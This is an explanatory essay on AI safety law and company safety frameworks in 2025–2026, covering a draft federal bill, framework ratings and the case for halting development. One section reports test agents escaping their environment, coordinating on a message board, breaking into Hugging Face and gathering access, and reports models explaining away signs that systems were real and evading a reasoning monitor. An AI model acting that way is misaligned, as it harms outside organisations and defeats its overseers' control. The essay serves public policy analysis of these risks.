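*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the deepest version of the third complaint. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, and Sarah Myers West wrote it at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. They argue that societies settled on tolerable levels of risk for nuclear and defence systems, and that engineers must show that a new system meets them. In their view, AI companies and safety organisations have replaced established methods with vaguer ones of their own, a change Khlaaf and Myers West call "safety revisionism". They argue that talk of an arms race and of human extinction then makes lower standards seem reasonable, including for military uses that could kill people now.

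The American laws focus on catastrophic harm. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that contributed to 500 deaths in separate incidents would fall outside this definition, as would an AI system that unfairly rejected a million job applicants.

Supporters can reply that one law doesn't have to cover everything. MultiState notes that New York has also passed rules on chatbots and on labelling synthetic media. Legislators can evidently deal with more than one kind of harm, but their time is limited and companies can still influence what they take up first.

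The objection that companies choose the level of risk has no comparably good reply. Legislators could have set the acceptable level themselves, but in all three laws they left that decision to the company. Their lack of technical knowledge doesn't excuse this, because how many expected deaths to tolerate is a political question. A legislature could set a limit and leave engineers to argue about whether a model meets it.

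### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The United States has no equivalent federal law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

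Members of Congress have proposed going further. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require assessments by licensed outside evaluators. A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

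### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft is an unusually good test of the charges of regulatory capture because it shows what a company asks for in private.

The draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. AI companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment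 did not depend on the results.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects the main objections. Evaluators would not need a licence or have to meet an official standard. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The ban on payment by results would not prevent this, because a company that cannot withhold a fee after a bad report can still hire a more lenient evaluator next time.

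To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement or the evaluators'. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, said the federal bill made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

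The word "imminent" may be the biggest obstacle. Suppose evaluators find a 1% chance that, within five years, a model will help cause a pandemic that kills ten million people. The expected toll is 100,000 deaths, 2,000 times the bill's figure of 50, but a judge could reasonably decide that the harm was not imminent.

The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including California's and New York's, and stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Since the Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or for safe models, only Congress could strengthen the rules afterwards. Calvin thinks the draft would probably make it harder for courts to restrict a dangerous model than it is now.

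Hashim does credit the draft with improving on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including company security, containment failures and automated AI research. There is also a reasonable case for involving a court, because an official who can block models without convincing a judge could use that power against political opponents. Hashim describes Anthropic as a company that a capricious administration has already targeted. But protection from arbitrary decisions doesn't require such a high threshold, or instructions that mention only the downsides of acting.

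Anthropic told Politico that the bill put into law proposals the company had advocated openly since June. They included mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested later proposals would address some of the other problems.

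Of the three charges, the draft best fits the one that companies write weak rules for themselves. It does little to support the idea of an expensive barrier, because evaluators who certify themselves and compete on price would probably be cheap. But lobbying counts as capture only if it succeeds, and in this case publication quickly led to a promise of changes.

### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks later, on 30 November, Dario Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

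1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models, and the government could block those that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
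4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

On several points, this is close to what critics of the October draft wanted.

| | Draft bill, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | A foreseeable, imminent risk above a set level of harm | An unacceptable risk to the public |
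| Who decides | A federal court | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| Outside evaluators | Register, with no licence | Government agencies or licensed organisations |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden | Free to go further in most areas |

Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and strongly agrees. Amodei also opposes weakening companies' liability for harm they cause through carelessness, and says obeying an AI law should not shield them from it. These principles are still only an essay, though, and weak definitions in a bill could undo any of them.

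A suspicious reader could see the principles as a subtler form of regulatory capture. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators. It also now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models, a small version of the waiting period that Amodei suggests for the speed limit. Complying with rules based on these practices would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. If every company slowed down equally, the leading company would also keep its lead.

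However, a power to block training and internal use would probably affect the leading company first, because its models would reach dangerous capabilities first. That is a real disadvantage, and the October draft did much more to protect Anthropic from it. Amodei argues for binding rules on the grounds that a single unsafe company could endanger the public even if most companies behave safely, and this argument holds whatever the motive. It makes sense to have somebody else write the definitions because of Anthropic's self-interest, but that self-interest is a poor reason to reject the principles.

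*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly response outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI regulation a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate. If Congress passes a law, New York's law will already be in force, and the states will want to know whether the federal law replaces their own.

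## Whether the frameworks have lowered risk

Legislators have started to give staged frameworks legal force, although nobody has shown that the frameworks make AI safer. Reviewers have given most of them low scores, and even a good framework doesn't guarantee that the company behind it will act well. The most informative evidence comes from 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside organisations' systems without permission during testing.

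### What would count as evidence

A framework lowers risk only if it makes a company do something it would not otherwise have done. It might prevent harm, for example if an attacker gives up because of a filter that one of its thresholds required, but attackers rarely disclose abandoned attempts. New safeguards and changed decisions are easier to find, but the company may have had other reasons for them, such as fear of lawsuits or bad publicity.

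Cybersecurity offers a comparison, because OpenAI's framework has thresholds for it and Anthropic's does not. Anthropic still declined to release Mythos to the public because the model was so good at finding software flaws. Companies would therefore probably have adopted some of their safeguards even without thresholds. The comparison isn't clean, because Anthropic had already built filters and vetting for its biological weapons threshold and may have found them easy to extend.

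The evidence that thresholds matter is better in biology. Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and Holden Karnofsky credits the company's Responsible Scaling Policy with getting busy departments to work on preventing jailbreaks. Karnofsky helped design the policy, so he isn't neutral, but he said this while explaining why Anthropic was right to drop other parts of it.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company now monitors the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For models in the class of Astra, which OpenAI thought might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, it also monitors reasoning during all other tool use. This extra monitoring closely follows the threshold for critical capability, but OpenAI was also tightening its safeguards in response to the July break-in, so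 outsiders can't tell how much the threshold achieved alone.

Companies and critics can also disagree about what a framework requires. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it had complied and called the relevant wording in its framework ambiguous. Ambiguous wording does little to constrain a company that can interpret it for itself after a release.

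### Why the absence of catastrophe shows little

No frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind the frameworks describe, but this is very weak evidence that the frameworks have lowered risk. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 2% without frameworks and 1% with them, the chance of avoiding one for three years would be 94% without frameworks (0.98^3) and 97% with them (0.99^3). Someone who was 50% confident that frameworks halve the risk should be only 51% confident after three years without a catastrophe.

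Even that may overstate the change, because for most of those three years the models were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe even without safeguards. METR's main reason for thinking the risk from Anthropic's models was low in July is still the models' limited capability.

### How reviewers score the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks. Its 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

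These figures are very low partly because the standard is demanding. It comes from a risk management framework that one of the study's authors helped propose, and a young field would do badly against aviation on almost any scale. Comparing the companies with one another is fairer. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so scientific immaturity can't explain the whole shortfall. The gap is widest in governance, where the best existing practices would earn 75% and the median company gets 20%. The median score for appointing an executive to oversee risk was zero, although this requires no research.

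Most companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for dangers that were not already on their lists. None reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. On loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would apply. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the frameworks may be better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

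For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including current harms and openness as well as safety frameworks. In the index, "existential safety" covers preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Change from previous edition | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
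| Anthropic | C+ | None | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | Down from C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | None | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | Up from D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | Down from D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | None | D- | F |
| xAI | F | Down from D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | Down from D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | New to the index | F | F |

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so its grades warrant some caution. SaferAI also ranked Anthropic first, but both groups relied largely on the same public documents and could have made the same mistakes.

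### What the scores cannot show

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect what companies do, and that they assessed whether commitments existed, not how good they were. For example, the study ranked Anthropic first when it came out in December 2025, but the company's main filters against biological weapons had by then been off for its contractors for seven months. Nobody could have learned this from reading the framework. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) likewise cautions that the institute's grades do not certify how safely a model behaves in use.

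The top four companies in the July index are also the four whose models are known to have entered outside systems. These companies have some of the most capable models, and they probably search harder for incidents and publish more of what they find, so the overlap does not show that better frameworks cause break-ins. A company with an F could have had a worse incident without noticing, so the number of known incidents is a poor way to rank companies.

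### The OpenAI incident

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on very difficult cybersecurity tasks in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents that were supposed to work separately escaped, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to look for answers. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents recognised that this was wrong and withdrew.

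The test contributed to the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents seldom gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the security team fixed part of the problem, but its leaders did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and the tests resumed. An alert on 19 July led to a full investigation. The next day, OpenAI connected the activity to an attack that Hugging Face had already made public, and on 21 July it disclosed its own role.

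OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but nobody had applied them to these tests. The company later found that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. As with Anthropic's contractors, a useful safeguard existed but wasn't running everywhere it was needed.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had described another escape the day before. In that incident, the company paused an unreleased model that had left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

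### What the other companies found

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed.

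That search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic found that case in August while gathering records for METR, then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When it told the public | Longest delay before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | First signs in May; break-in from about 10 July | 19–20 July | 21 July | About eight weeks from the first signs |
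| Anthropic's first three | April at the earliest | 24 July | 30 July | At least three months |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | September | About eight months |

Most of the delay came before the companies understood what had happened. OpenAI spoke publicly a day after linking its agents to the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic took six days to disclose its first three cases. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would therefore have done little to shorten the delay, but a requirement to monitor tests as they run might have shortened it considerably.

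Meta disclosed an incident on 5 August and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Irregular had also run the tests in which Anthropic's models reached the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in one of the institute's tests. Anthropic explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini model had hacked three companies.

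Anthropic at first described the incidents involving its models as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it revised that view, concluding that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. Its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

### Whether the frameworks covered the risk

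The frameworks only partly covered incidents like the July break-in. OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for cyberattack capabilities, but it calls for safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and OpenAI did not announce until August that a model might have reached that level. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, and it was being tested at the time.

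Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its threshold for misaligned models covers sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, but not a model that recklessly enters an unrelated company's systems to finish an exercise. Google DeepMind has a level for help with severe cyberattacks and another for stealth, but neither clearly covers a test that accidentally reaches the real internet. Meta has provisions on loss of control, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers counted among several worthwhile but "entirely inadequate" efforts.

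All these frameworks rely on tests to reveal danger, but they focus much less on the danger of running the tests. Testers often remove safeguards to see the most a model can do. That was reasonable when models were weak, but it can now make a test riskier than a public release. In one test, OpenAI found that giving the model ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

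The companies changed their behaviour afterwards. OpenAI paused some training, kept its largest planned run of one type on hold, and wrote clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve its restart. It also let two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spend six days on its premises. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they reported that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they noted.

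Anthropic introduced stricter rules for outside testers. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company let them resume cybersecurity tests of unreleased models before the full investigation had finished.

These decisions lost the companies time and money, so they are some of the best evidence that safety concerns can change what a developer does. But an accident prompted most of them, and only some were related to a threshold. The frameworks may have helped indirectly, since OpenAI already had a board committee that could oversee the investigation and a framework for reviewing the results.

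### The case for learning gradually

Supporters of gradual frameworks can point out that the summer's mistakes were survivable and that people learned from them quickly. One company's disclosure led another to find unnoticed break-ins, and by 30 September the United States Senate was holding a hearing on the subject. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president told senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done. Those facts would not exist if developers had stopped development in 2023.

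There are also signs that developers can correct the problems they find. In a simulation Anthropic based on its worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A 30% rate is still alarming, and the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the setting was a simulation, so the result may not carry over to real systems. But it is a measurable improvement on a problem that Anthropic had not known to test for a few months earlier.

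On this view, the frameworks have to improve faster than the danger grows, but they don't have to be good enough for superhuman AI yet. In the meantime, they give companies and governments practice at measuring capabilities, staffing safety teams and working with outside evaluators, all of which a government would need to enforce anything stricter.

Developers who plan to learn gradually may need to slow down when a lesson takes longer than expected, and the plan is much less attractive if they can't. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that the world lacks the tools to do this now, and that competition discourages any company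 or country from slowing down alone.

### The case for stopping

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of superhuman AI for over two decades, thinks no amount of such practice will be enough. Its best-known argument for this view is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because developers train models instead of designing them, a model will almost certainly end up with goals that differ from the intended ones. In a weak model, this causes strange behaviour that the developer can correct. A model much more capable than people would predict that the developer might correct it, and would have good reason to behave well until the developer no longer could. The developer would have tested its methods only on systems too weak to defeat them, and those methods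 would then have to work the first time on a system that could. They conclude that governments should agree to halt development worldwide.

If they are right, a staged framework fails at the stage where it matters most, because it relies on the developer noticing that something is wrong, and a sufficiently capable model could prevent that. Evidence from the summer gives this argument some support. Anthropic tested new monitors on its earlier incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated, although the model was apparently not trying to deceive it.

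The speed of automated research could make oversight even harder. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) guesses there is about a 50% chance that AI will be doing the whole research process by the end of 2028. He expects companies to run groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. People would then be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, relying on AI-written explanations to understand what was happening. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

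Some in this camp want less than a complete halt. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban only on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported building it. The institute's response to a joint statement by heads of state, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), asked for immediate limits on using AI to improve AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quotes a congresswoman asking how many more AI engineers and scientists would have to warn of catastrophe before legislators regulated the industry.

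The case for stopping depends on predictions about systems that don't exist yet, and current models fit those predictions only partly. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or had tried to evade oversight. But some of OpenAI's agents abandoned their own tasks and started gathering access and information for the group.

### The facts that divide them

Much of the disagreement is about how many survivable mistakes will come before the first unsurvivable one, and whether developers will learn what they need to from them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer's methods have 16 faults, and that once models are powerful enough, each fault has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that each survivable mistake lets the developer fix half of the remaining faults. With n faults left, the chance of catastrophe is 1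 − 0.9^n.

| Survivable incidents beforehand | Original faults left | Chance of catastrophe if there are no other faults | Chance if eight more faults appear only in powerful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 81% | 92% |
| 1 | 8 | 57% | 81% |
| 2 | 4 | 34% | 72% |
| 4 | 1 | 10% | 61% |

Learning from incidents works well if they are frequent and powerful models fail in the same ways as weaker ones. If powerful models have faults that weaker ones lack, even perfect learning from earlier incidents leaves a 57% chance of catastrophe in this example. MIRI expects such faults, above all the ability to hide bad intentions successfully. Anthropic found that its incidents were severe forms of behaviour it had already seen, which suggests that, so far, more powerful models fail in familiar ways. But a familiar tendency can still produce a new danger, as when OpenAI's agents on separate tasks unexpectedly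 organised themselves into a group.

The number of incidents that people can learn from depends on how quickly capabilities grow. If Kokotajlo's guess is about right, developers may have only two more years to learn before AI does the research. Several more incidents like July's might happen in that time, but it leaves little time to turn the lessons into law.

The example also assumes that developers fix half of the remaining faults after each incident, which is optimistic. OpenAI saw warning signs in May and resumed testing in July without understanding them. As their models improved, four leading companies weakened their promises to pause. However, the changes after July were quick and expensive, though it is too early to know how long they will last.

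It is still unclear whether governments could enforce a halt. They would need to detect large training runs in other countries and stop companies from continuing in secret. A halt that only the most careful developers obeyed could leave everyone worse off. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for tools to slow automated research, and a halt would require some of the same tools, such as ways to verify how developers are using their computing power. People on both sides therefore have reason to want governments to start building them now, even if they disagree about when to use them.
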